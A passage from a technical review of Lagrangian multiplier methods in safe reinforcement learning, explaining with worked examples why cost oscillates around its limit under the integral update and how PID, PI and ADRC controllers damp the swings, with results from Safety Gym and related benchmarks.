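Spoor and colleagues also read off the multiplier that should produce a given cost and trained new agents with it. The table shows the results for the Point robot.

| Task | Intended cost | Fixed λ | Return | Actual cost |
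|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 45.2 | 4.8 |
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 43.4 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 3.8 | 14.1 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 0.3 | 11.4 |
| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 5.0 | 28.1 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 0.9 | 11.9 |

No single multiplier works across tasks. For an intended cost of 25, the right value was about six times as high on Button as on Push, even with the training signals rescaled so that reward and cost count equally at λ = 1 on every task. On Goal, doubling λ cut return by three quarters.

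Even a multiplier chosen for the task was unreliable. On Circle, the multiplier meant to give a cost of 25 gave 4.8. On Ant, the multiplier for the same cost gave an average return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697 across seeds. Spoor and colleagues attribute the misses partly to smoothing, and take the variation between seeds as a sign that training is sensitive to λ. Ties may also contribute, since in the coin example, moving λ from 0.19 to 0.21 changes the best policy's cost from 100 to 0.

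Learning the multiplier brought cost much closer to the limit. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 10 and 25 on the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 on the velocity tasks. In all 16 settings, its average cost ended between 78% and 111% of the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian's cost ended between 18.5 and 20.8 on six tasks with a limit of 20.

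Spoor and colleagues' average results fit the theory better than the scattered results that Ji and colleagues found, but individual seeds differed widely. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the standard deviation of cost was 191.

The slope of the frontier shows how much return a slightly looser limit would add. Spoor and colleagues call this the limit's restrictiveness. On Circle, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, while on Button the slope is about the same throughout.

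On Goal, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return from 6.6 to 22.8. On Walker2d, raising the limit from 25 to 400 increased return by only 9%. The theorem puts the best policy exactly at the limit in both cases, but a policy that stays well below it would lose far more return on Goal than on Walker2d.

Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. If the agent is free to mix policies, a true frontier can't get steeper as the cost limit rises, because choosing at random between a policy near 25 and one well above 300 would beat some of the points in between. The curve therefore shows what PPO achieved with fixed multipliers, after smoothing, and understates the return that is possible.

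The trade-off curve also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on Circle, Soft Actor-Critic, another popular algorithm, produced a less favorable curve.

Because a method can do well at one limit and badly at another, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at several limits, taken from steep and flat parts of its curve:

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 |
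| Goal | 15, 40 |
| Button | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5, 400 |

The usual limit of 25 isn't among them. However, very strict limits can make methods hard to tell apart. With the limit of 20, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* found that every method's return on Push and Button fell to near zero. Spoor and colleagues' lower limit for Push is 10, where PPO-Lagrangian's return was only 0.59.

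## Why the multiplier update makes cost oscillate and overshoot

When a limit binds, the best permitted policy has a cost equal to the limit, and the multiplier λ can stop changing there. But the cost can cross the limit many times during training without settling. λ depends on all the costs measured so far, so when the cost returns to the limit, λ is often far from the value that would keep it there.

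### A running total of past errors

The multiplier update is a form of integral control because λ is a running total of past errors (the gaps between measured cost and the limit), scaled by the learning rate K. Stooke and colleagues describe the learning agent as the system under control, λ as the control input, and the cost limit as the setpoint, like the temperature setting on a thermostat.

When an agent first becomes good enough at its task for its cost to reach the limit, λ is at or near zero because cost has been below the limit until then. The agent is therefore learning almost entirely from reward, and its cost keeps rising. λ rises too, but it takes a number of updates to become large enough to stop the increase.

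When cost starts to fall, it is still above the limit, so the multiplier λ keeps growing. λ stops growing only when cost is back at the limit. By then the penalty is much larger than the agent needs to stay there, so cost falls well below the limit. Now λ shrinks, and once it is low enough, cost rises again. By the time cost reaches the limit, λ is back near zero and the cycle repeats. The first rise above the limit is the overshoot, and the repeated swings are the oscillation.

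λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does, which engineers call a 90-degree lag because a full cycle is 360 degrees. The lag comes from the summing. A running total grows for as long as the numbers added to it are positive, so it is largest when they have just fallen to zero.

Stooke and colleagues show this pattern for Doggo on the Button task with a cost limit of 200. Cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, which they call characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers. They saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments. In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues also found that the Lagrangian method "tends to jiggle around the threshold" on other simulated robots.

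### An example with numbers

Two equations are enough to produce the cycle:

rate of change of cost = 5 − 10λ

rate of change of λ = 0.01 × (cost − 25)

This example treats time as continuous and measures it in policy updates. With no penalty, cost rises by 5 unsafe steps per update, because the agent earns more reward by taking more risks. A multiplier λ of 0.5 would hold cost steady. The example starts when cost reaches the limit of 25 with λ at zero.

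| Updates (rounded) | Cost | λ | Stage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | Cost is rising fastest |
| 5 | 40.8 | 0.5 | Cost peaks |
| 10 | 25 | 1 | λ peaks and cost is falling fastest |
| 15 | 9.2 | 0.5 | Cost is at its lowest |
| 20 | 25 | 0 | The cycle starts again |

The exact solution after t updates is

cost = 25 + 15.8 sin(0.316t)

λ = 0.5 − 0.5 cos(0.316t)

One cycle takes 2π/0.316, or about 19.9, updates. Cost crosses the limit of 25 twice per cycle and λ crosses 0.5 twice, but never at the same time. Cost averages exactly 25 over a full cycle, even though it is above the limit half the time.

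Starting λ at the correct value doesn't prevent the cycle if the agent is still untrained. Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and cost starts at 0. Because cost is below the limit, λ falls to zero after about two updates, when cost is still below 6. λ stays at zero until cost reaches 25, where the cycle in the table begins.

Stooke and colleagues likewise point out that in real training, λ can drift away from its optimal value even if it happens to start there, because each round improves the policy only partially. The starting value still matters in practice, and Chow and colleagues chose it by trying a range of values.

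### Mass, spring and friction

The mathematics of these swings is older than safe reinforcement learning. In 1988, Platt and Barr analyzed the same kind of update in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, for neural networks that minimize one quantity while holding another at zero. In *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization*, Platt later traced the method to an economic model that Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1958.

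In the notation of reinforcement learning, let θ be the list of numbers that define the policy network. Training changes θ and λ at the rates

θ′ = ∇J_r − λ∇J_c

λ′ = K(J_c − d)

A prime means the rate of change during training, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. The equations leave out the floor at zero, so they apply while λ is positive. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second into it gives

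θ″ + Aθ′ + K(J_c − d)∇J_c = 0

A = λ∇²J_c − ∇²J_r

where ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how a quantity curves as θ changes.

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term acts as the spring, pulling the policy back toward the limit more strongly the further cost is from it. The first term acts as inertia, which a policy following a fixed gradient would not have. The inertia arises because λ carries the effect of past errors forward, so the policy keeps moving after cost has returned to the limit.

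The middle term is friction, and A is called the damping matrix. Its effect is clearest from the system's energy:

E = ½|θ′|² + ½K(J_c − d)²

The first part is kinetic energy, and the second is energy stored in the spring. The total changes at the rate −θ′ᵀAθ′. If A is positive definite, this rate is negative whenever the policy is moving, so the swings lose energy. Platt and Barr proved that the system then settles at a point that satisfies the constraint, provided θ and λ stay bounded. If A is zero, the energy stays constant and the swings continue forever. If A is negative in the direction of motion, the swings grow.

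The numerical example has no friction because its trade-off is a straight line: each extra unsafe step brings another 0.5 of reward, whatever the cost already is. Suppose instead that risk has diminishing returns. The next unsafe step is still worth 0.5 at a cost of 25, but 0.01 less for every step above that and 0.01 more for every step below. The cost equation becomes

rate of change of cost = 5 − 10λ − 0.1 × (cost − 25)

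Cost now peaks at about 37.6, falls to 17.4, rises to 29.6 and falls to 22.2. Each swing is about 40% smaller than the one before, and cost settles at 25.

Platt and Barr tested problems with and without damping. In one, an elastic loop shrank while the constraints pulled it onto the cities of a traveling salesman's route. The objective was quadratic and the constraints were piecewise linear, which guarantees positive damping, and the loop settled. In another, a network had to recover a grid of zeros and ones from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, and the basic method oscillated without damping until they added a penalty term.

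A constrained Markov decision process resembles the linear problem more than the quadratic one. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) writes it in a standard way, in terms of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action, and cost has the same form. Both are linear in the frequencies, so neither has curvature to damp the swings. Any bends in the trade-off between return and cost come from the bounds on which frequencies are possible.

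The frequencies depend nonlinearly on a neural network's parameters, so A is rarely exactly zero in deep reinforcement learning. But it isn't guaranteed to be positive definite.

### Noise, delay and the floor at zero

In real training, the algorithm also has to estimate cost from a few dozen episodes. In the example, an estimate that is 10 steps too high raises λ by 0.1, a fifth of the value that holds cost steady, and the error stays in the running total until later errors offset it. Random errors like this keep even a damped system from settling. This fits the strong oscillation that Ji and colleagues saw on the more random navigation tasks.

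Delay makes the swings larger. If the example runs in discrete updates, with λ adjusted before the policy as in PPO-Lagrangian, the swings stay the same size. If the policy update uses the λ from one round earlier, the swings grow by about 5% per update and more than double in each cycle. Old data can cause a similar delay. Yu, Song and colleagues (*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) warn that a multiplier that responds only to violations can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

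The floor at zero stops this growth. During a very large swing, λ reaches zero while cost is still below the limit, and it stays at zero until cost rises back to 25. The next cycle then starts from the first row of the table. So in the continuous version of the example, the largest swing that can repeat is between 9 and 41.

While λ is at its floor, the update discards negative errors, so the average cost over a long run can be somewhat below the limit. Some methods also set a maximum for λ, which has the opposite effect because it discards positive errors. If the maximum in the example were below 0.5, the penalty could never stop cost from rising.

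### How fast the multiplier should move

In the undamped example, the period is 2π/√(10K), and cost swings by 5/√(10K) on either side of the limit. Quadrupling K halves both the period and the size of the swing. Cost then moves between about 17 and 33 and completes a cycle in 10 updates, while λ still goes from 0 to 1 and back.

Stooke and colleagues found the same relationship when they trained Doggo on level 2 of Goal with a cost limit of 50. As they raised K, the cost swings became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared. Return also fell at the highest values of K.

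On the Button task, cost oscillated with K at 0.001. With K at 0.1, cost responded quickly to the limit, but long-term return was lower. A plot of λ/(1 + λ), the share of the policy update that comes from cost, showed that the higher K made this share swing repeatedly between extremes, so the agent was learning almost entirely from reward in some rounds and almost entirely from cost in others.

The simulations in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) seem to contradict this, because a higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller. This is probably because the algorithm uses the same learning rate for the policy and the multiplier, whereas Stooke and colleagues changed only the multiplier's. The size of the swings depends on how fast the multiplier moves relative to the policy, so doubling both rates in the example halves the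 period but leaves cost swinging between 9 and 41.

Updating the multiplier faster also adds no damping. Platt and Barr found that strengthening the constraint made the system oscillate faster and take longer to converge. Platt later saw the effect in an electronic circuit that solved a small optimization problem. When he increased the force toward the constraint without increasing the damping, the voltages oscillated around their target before settling.

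Convergence proofs, by contrast, usually require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work on simulated robots, describes a proof of this type. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, with λ kept below a fixed maximum. The policy then has time to adapt to each penalty before the penalty changes much.

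A slow multiplier can prevent oscillation, but it prolongs the overshoot. In the version of the example with diminishing returns, cost stops oscillating if K is 0.00025 or lower. At exactly 0.00025, cost rises to about 62 and takes about 90 updates to come back to within 5 of the limit. Stooke and colleagues object to the proofs because, if λ changes slowly, training may produce many policies that violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

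### The best multiplier for a fixed policy

Yu and colleagues explain why calculating the exact multiplier after every round, instead of moving toward it in small steps, doesn't work with the ordinary Lagrangian. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is smallest at λ = 0 if cost is below the limit, and at the largest permitted λ if cost is above it. The exact multiplier therefore jumps from zero to the maximum as cost rises above the limit.

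Engineers call this bang-bang control because the controller has only two settings, fully off and fully on. The jump happens even if the cost measurement is perfect. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 25.1 gets the same penalty as one with a cost of 250.

The cost of a single policy therefore isn't enough to determine the multiplier that would hold cost at the limit. That multiplier is 0.5 in the example. It depends on how much reward the agent gains from extra risk, which doesn't affect the choice of λ while the policy is fixed. The usual update gets information about this multiplier only indirectly, from how cost changes over many rounds. A small K turns the jump into a gradual climb, while a very large K nearly reproduces the jump, as in the high-K run on Button.

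Bang-bang control can keep cost near the limit. If λ in the example switched between 0 and 1 after each whole update, cost would alternate between 25 and 30, which is much closer to the limit than a swing from 9 to 41. But this would hurt learning, because the agent would alternate between ignoring the cost and giving it far more weight than it needs.

### Safe on average

The multiplier update comes with a guarantee about average cost. The floor can only raise λ, so if there is no maximum, after N updates

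K × (sum of all errors) ≤ final λ − starting λ

If λ never goes above M, the average error over N updates is at most M/(KN), which shrinks toward zero as training continues. In the example, M is 1 and K is 0.01, so the errors never add up to more than 100, and after 1,000 updates the average cost is at most 0.1 above the limit.

This bound allows a violation in one round to be offset by unused allowance in another. Efroni and colleagues call this "cancellation of errors", and they distinguish two ways of adding up violations over a series of policies π₁, π₂ and so on:

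signed total = sum of (J_c(π_k) − d)

positive total = sum of max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

Policies below the limit offset policies above it in the signed total, but not in the positive total. In the example, the signed total returns to zero at the end of every cycle, while the positive total grows by 100 per cycle and reaches about 5,000 after 1,000 updates.

Müller and colleagues call these totals weak and strong regret. They point out that an algorithm could have zero weak regret while breaking the limit in every second episode, if it stayed equally far below the limit in the others. Zero weak regret is little reassurance when the agent learns in the real world, because a drone that hits a wall can't undo the damage by flying too cautiously in the next episode.

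A guarantee is useful only if the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average violation goes to zero. Efroni and colleagues tried to prove this for four algorithms, in problems small enough to list every state and action. Two of the algorithms solve a linear program before each episode to find the best policy for an optimistic estimate of the environment. Efroni and colleagues proved that even the positive total for these two grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes.

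The other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier, and their proof covers only the signed total. Efroni and colleagues believe this reflects how the methods behave, not just a weakness of the proof. Lagrangian methods remain attractive because the linear programs require too much computation when there are many states.

Müller and colleagues then checked whether the cancellation happens in practice. They generated small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward conflict with the constraint because in a purely random problem the constraint would be easy to satisfy and there would be no oscillation.

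The standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the experiment. The version it was compared with adds damping terms to both updates and has a proven guarantee on strong regret. The standard algorithm did better on weak regret and worse on strong regret, so a comparison based on weak regret alone would have ranked it higher despite its continued violations.

If strong regret grows slowly enough, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any given amount goes to zero, whereas a bound on weak regret allows that share to stay at one half forever. Even a bound on strong regret doesn't guarantee safety in every episode, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

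The guarantee on average cost doesn't cover the last policy, which people normally deploy. In the example, a policy drawn at random from a complete cycle has an expected cost of 25, but the last policy's cost depends on when training stops. Cost changes slowly near its peaks and quickly as it passes the limit, so only about a fifth of stopping times give a final cost within 5 of the limit, and more than a quarter give a cost above 35.

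## Adding proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier

If the swings in cost died out, the final policy's cost would no longer depend on when training stops. Stooke and colleagues make them die out by changing only the multiplier's update rule. They keep the running total of past errors (the integral term) and add one term for the present error (proportional) and another for how fast cost is rising (derivative). Engineers call this combination PID control, and it is among their most widely used techniques.

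### The algorithm

The designer chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. K_I is the multiplier's learning rate, written K until now. The running total I and the stored previous cost both start at zero. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm takes the measured cost J_c and computes

Δ = J_c − d

∂ = max(0, J_c − previous J_c)

I = max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

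The algorithm then stores J_c for the next round and updates the policy as PPO-Lagrangian does. Only I and the previous cost carry over between rounds, and the algorithm recomputes λ each round. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the ordinary multiplier update.

FSRL, a code library for safe reinforcement learning, uses gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 by default, in the order K_P, K_I, K_D. Suppose the limit is 25, the running total is 100 and the previous cost was 30. Three more rounds might go like this:

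| Cost | Δ | ∂ | I | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 0.5 + 0.055 + 0.5 = 1.055 |
| 28 | 3 | 0 | 113 | 0.15 + 0.057 + 0 = 0.207 |
| 22 | −3 | 0 | 110 | −0.15 + 0.055 + 0, raised to 0 |

The penalty drops by 80% in the second round, even though cost is still above the limit. With the integral term alone, λ would have stayed near 0.055 throughout and would still have been rising in the second round.

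Without the floor at zero on I, an untrained agent that spent 100 rounds at a cost of 5 would build up a total of −2,000, and its cost would then have to exceed the limit by a total of 2,000 before the integral term added any penalty. The floor on ∂ makes the derivative term oppose increases in cost without slowing decreases. The floor on λ is the same as in the ordinary update.

The integral term is still needed because the proportional and derivative terms are both zero when cost is steady at the limit. In the numerical example from the previous section, cost holds steady only if λ is 0.5. A proportional term with a gain of 0.063 reaches 0.5 only when cost is about 8 above the limit, so without an integral term cost would settle near 33. With an integral term, the running total grows until it provides the whole 0.5 and cost returns to the limit.

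*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) observes that the running total of errors grows very fast when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average of recent errors. This average falls to zero when cost stays at the limit, so it can no longer sustain a penalty there. If the policy needs a positive λ at the limit, cost has to stay somewhat above the limit to produce it.

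### Friction from the proportional term

The equations for the weight on a spring show why the proportional term damps the swings. A term K_P(J_c − d) in λ changes K_P times as fast as cost does, so the multiplier's rate of change becomes

λ′ = K_I(J_c − d) + K_P J_c′

Cost changes only because the policy does, which means J_c′ = ∇J_cᵀθ′. Differentiating the policy's equation and substituting, as before, gives

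θ″ + (A + K_P ∇J_c∇J_cᵀ)θ′ + K_I(J_c − d)∇J_c = 0

The new matrix is the product of the cost gradient with its own transpose, which has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only add friction. The system's energy falls by an extra K_P(J_c′)² per unit of time, and this extra loss is greatest when cost is changing fastest. Movement that leaves cost unchanged gets no extra friction, and if A is strongly negative, a small K_P won't stop the oscillations from growing.

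An older remedy, the quadratic penalty method of 1969, subtracts (c/2)(J_c − d)² from the objective. Platt and Barr had used a penalty of this kind to steady their own system. Its damping matrix is

A + c∇J_c∇J_cᵀ + c(J_c − d)∇²J_c

Stooke and colleagues see two drawbacks to it. It requires changing the objective used to train the policy, and the last term can reduce damping, depending on the curvature of the cost function.

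The penalty's gradient pushes the policy exactly as if λ were larger by c(J_c − d), which is the proportional term with K_P = c. Without the floors at zero, both methods therefore move the policy along the same path. The curvature term isn't a real difference between them, because proportional control has the same curvature inside A, where λ now includes the proportional part. The advantage of proportional control is convenience, since it alters a single number that the programmer can smooth or clip without changing the policy's learning algorithm.

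### The example with damping

In the numerical example, cost changes at a rate of 5 − 10λ per update and K_I is 0.01. Writing x for cost − 25, the proportional term turns the example into

x″ + 10K_P x′ + 0.1x = 0

The swings disappear once (10K_P)² reaches 4 × 0.1, or K_P ≈ 0.063. Engineers call this critical damping. Below it, cost still crosses the limit, and above it, cost creeps back more slowly than necessary. Starting as before, with cost at 25 and λ at zero, the exact solutions give

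| K_P | Highest cost | Lowest cost afterwards | Updates until cost stays within 1 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.8 | 9.2 | never |
| 0.032 | 33.6 | 23.6 | 18 |
| 0.063 | 30.8 | 25 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 29.2 | 25 | 17 |

At critical damping, λ rises to 0.57 and settles at 0.5, where it previously swung between 0 and 1.

Some overshoot remains even with damping. The integral term must reach 0.5 before cost can settle at the limit, so with K_I at 0.01 the errors have to add up to 50, whatever K_P is. A larger K_P only spreads this excess over more updates. The excess is still far smaller than in the undamped cycle, where violations add up to about 5,000 after 1,000 updates.

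K_P can also be too large. If the example runs in discrete updates, a gain above 0.195 makes the cost jump from one side of the limit to the other, by a larger amount each time. Ji and colleagues likewise warn that in real training the multiplier oscillates when the proportional gain is too large.

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, reach the same conclusions for constrained problems outside reinforcement learning. They study PI control, which has no derivative term. For quadratic problems, they show that critical damping may be impossible without a proportional term. They also explain why momentum, a standard way to speed up neural network training, doesn't help. Ordinary momentum on the multiplier is equivalent to a PI controller with a smoothed error and a negative proportional gain, so it raises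 λ more when cost is improving and less when cost is getting worse.

They compared the methods on a small classification problem with a known optimal multiplier. Only the PI controller converged to it. Plain gradient steps, momentum and Adam did not, even with the best settings found in a search. The Adam result matters here because SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian updates its multiplier with Adam.

### Slowing cost before it reaches the limit

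The integral and proportional terms add no penalty while a new agent's cost is still below the limit. The derivative term can, because it responds to any rise. Suppose the example starts from a cost of zero with K_D at 0.05 and no proportional term. While cost is climbing toward the limit, λ is 0.05 times the rate of climb, so

rate = 5 − 10 × 0.05 × rate

and the rate is 3.3 per update instead of 5. Cost reaches the limit after 7.5 updates rather than 5, and peaks at 37.9 rather than 40.8.

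But cost then keeps cycling between about 12 and 38. In the spring equation, the derivative term acts as extra mass. It slows the policy's response in any direction that changes cost, and weakens both the spring and any friction. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

The proportional term can also cancel the derivative term. When cost is below the limit, Δ is negative, which makes the proportional term negative too. With K_P at 0.063, the two terms add up to a positive penalty only when cost is within 4 of the limit, and the peak falls only from 30.8 to 30.4. Stooke and colleagues measured the rise in cost over 15 rounds instead of one. For a steady climb, this makes the derivative term 15 times as large, so it starts to slow the agent much earlier.

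Both new terms respond immediately to the latest cost estimate, including its noise. Stooke and colleagues smoothed them with moving averages, keeping 95% of the old value each round for the proportional term. Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to treat demographic groups equally and found that, without smoothing, the proportional term amplified the noise and the multipliers became unstable. With heavy smoothing, the PI controller reduced the worst violation faster than plain gradient steps and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89%.

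### Tests in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO, chose the gains by hand and trained agents on four Safety Gym environments. Most of their tests used PI control, with the derivative term switched off.

Doggo was trained on the first level of Button with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With K_I at 0.01 and no proportional term, both cost and return oscillated. Setting K_P to 1 damped the oscillations, and cost followed each limit while return remained good. The published curves show one run for each limit and method.

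A broader test used Doggo on level 2 of Goal, with a limit of 50. Raising K_I alone had reduced the oscillations but eventually lowered the agent's return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations were indistinguishable from noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1. A designer could therefore be wrong about K_I by a factor of several hundred and still get an agent that had a fairly high return and stayed near its limit.

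To compare whole training runs, they used the positive total from the previous section, which counts only the excess above the limit. PI control lowered this total in all four environments when K_I was below 0.1. At higher values, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On Goal, PI control also produced combinations of high return and low total violation that the ordinary update didn't reach at any K_I. Each point averages four runs.

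The runs on Button show how damping preserves return. The very fast integral term had made the penalty swing between extremes. PI control with a K_I 100 times smaller kept the penalty fairly steady, so the agent could learn from reward in every round.

Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot on Button, with or without the proportional term, and made cost approach the limit of 200 more slowly. Stooke and colleagues consider the slower approach useful for a system that learns while people monitor its safety, because it gives them more time to intervene.

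### Removing the dependence on reward scale

The right gains depend on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the multiplier that holds cost at the limit becomes 10 times as large. Unless the gains also grow tenfold, training behaves as if they had been divided by 10. The right gains can also change within a single run, as the agent gets better at earning reward.

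Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows

(1 − u)∇J_r − uβ∇J_c, where β = |∇J_r| / |∇J_c|

The factor β makes the two gradients equally long, so at λ = 1 reward and cost have equal influence in any environment.

They tested this with the Point robot on the Goal task, multiplying rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 while keeping the gains fixed. Without β, the three runs differed widely, and with the largest rewards λ had not settled by the end of the run. With β, the learning curves were nearly identical. An alternative that compared how far each objective would move the policy's action probabilities also worked, but less uniformly.

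Rescaling lets the same gains be used across reward scales, but tasks still differ in other ways, such as how noisy the cost is and how much return a little extra risk brings.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers have found the gains harder to choose. *Saute RL*, a 2022 paper that proposes a different safety method, reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. On its version of Car Goal, PID control had a lower average cost during training than TRPO-Lagrangian (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64).

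Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the ordinary gradient update with PID control on four navigation tasks in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of their work on trade-off curves. They concluded that PID control "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it", having found that it can reduce oscillation but doesn't consistently make training more stable or improve performance.

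The later version adds the four velocity tasks. These are the averages over ten seeds:

| Task and limit | Gradient update: return (cost) | PI control: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Walker2d, 25 | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Ant, 25 | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) |
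| Walker2d, 400 | 3,400 (381.7) | 4,089 (417.8) |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 2,940 (315.4) | 3,366 (387.0) |
| Ant, 400 | 2,727 (323.5) | 2,204 (376.7) |

The gradient update ended closer to the cost limit than PI control on all four tasks when the limit was 25, but PI control ended closer on three when the limit was 400.

This comparison is weak evidence about damping, however, because Spoor and colleagues set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001. With that K_P, the proportional term adds only 0.01 to λ for an excess of 100 unsafe steps. Stooke and colleagues made K_P 100 times as large as K_I in their runs on Button at four limits, and FSRL's default gains have the same ratio. Spoor and colleagues were in effect testing a slow integral controller with very little damping. They acknowledge that they tried only one setting and that a wider search would be more informative.

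Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, ran a wider search on a harder problem. A simulated ball had to circle within a boundary while going neither too fast nor too slowly. Each of these three constraints had its own multiplier. They trained agents with all 30 combinations of two values of K_P, five of K_I and three of K_D, using five seeds for each combination. Costs followed their limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001. Lim and Yoo suggest that the robustness Stooke and colleagues found with one constraint weakens when several multipliers act on the same policy. However, each of their curves averages over all values of the other two gains, so bad combinations could mask a good one at another K_I.

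PID control has nevertheless become a standard option. FSRL uses it in all its Lagrangian agents, including the one named PPOLagrangian. In Safety-Gymnasium's results, PPO-Lagrangian means the integral-only method, so two papers that report results under this name may have used different controllers. *CSPO*, a 2026 paper, says that PID control reduces oscillation but adds more settings to tune. ADRC, a 2026 generalization of PID control, was developed partly because PID control needs retuning for each environment.

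OmniSafe's code smooths the proportional and derivative terms and caps the penalty. Its documentation gives a formula that adds the three terms to the previous λ, but the code calculates λ afresh each round, as Stooke and colleagues do. Anyone who implemented the documented formula would add K_P Δ to the old λ every round. These additions would accumulate, turning the proportional term into a second integral term with no damping effect.

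### The target is still the limit

The proportional and derivative terms change how cost approaches its steady value, but not the value itself. Once cost is steady, the derivative term is zero, and a positive integral term still stops changing only when cost is at the limit, as in the ordinary update.

The proportional term also lowers the penalty faster after cost falls below the limit. In the calculation with FSRL's gains, a cost of 22 removed the penalty entirely, whereas the integral term alone would have lowered it only slightly. Better damping therefore shortens periods of unnecessary caution as well as periods of violation.

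Sohrabi and colleagues measured this effect in an image classifier that could use at most 30% of the weights in each layer. With the ordinary update, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit because the multiplier had grown too large. With PI control, they ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and training accuracy rose from 92.0% to 95.1%. Raising the proportional gain further left the classifier slightly over the limit. The PID version's costs in the Doom benchmark fit the same pattern, ending close to the limit on either side.

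The derivative term doesn't lower the target either. Stooke and colleagues raised the Point robot's cost limit on the Goal task from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps. Cost then rose with or without the derivative term, but the term made the rise more gradual and reduced overshoot.

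## Other ways to steady the multiplier

PID control damps the swings in cost, but a designer usually has to tune its gains for each task. Later methods give the controller a moving target, recalculate the multiplier from scratch in every round, add a quadratic term to the policy's objective, or correct the cost estimate used in the update. Several of them also change the cost at which training settles, so a lower violation rate doesn't always mean better damping.

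### A target that moves to the limit

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is a technique for controlling machines whose behavior engineers can't model exactly. In January 2026, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* adapted it to the multiplier.

Ordinary methods compare cost with the limit from the start of training. ADRC compares it with a target r that moves smoothly from the starting cost c₀ to the limit. If cost isn't changing at the start, the target after t updates is

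r = d + (c₀ − d)(1 + at)e^(−at)

where a sets the speed. With a limit of 25 and a = 0.1, a policy that starts at a cost of 100 has a target of 80 after 10 updates, 55 after 20 and 28 after 50. The multiplier therefore doesn't have to remove the whole excess at once.

An untrained agent often starts below the limit, and in that case the target rises. From a starting cost of 5, the target reaches only 10 after 10 updates. A policy with a cost of 20 at that point already gets a penalty, because it is well above the target even though it is under the limit.

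ADRC also has an observer, a running estimate of everything besides λ that makes cost speed up or slow down, such as noise and changes in the policy. The controller includes this estimate in λ to cancel the disturbance. Substituting the observer's equations into the rule for λ gives

λ = K_P e + K_I × (sum of e) + K_D × (rate of change of e) − r″

K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁, K_D = k₂ + ω

where e is the gap between cost and target, r″ is the target's second derivative, k₁ and k₂ are gains that the designer chooses, and ω is the observer's gain. This is PID control with a moving target and linked gains. If ω is constant and the target is always the limit, it is exactly PID control.

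The algorithm sets ω itself. A theorem shows that the system is stable when ω is above a lower bound, which depends on how sensitive the disturbance is to the cost and to the cost's rate of change. ADRC estimates these sensitivities from the measured costs and uses the largest ratio it finds. Two nearly equal costs in a row can make that ratio very large, so noise probably raises ω and all three gains with it.

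### What ADRC's headline figures compare

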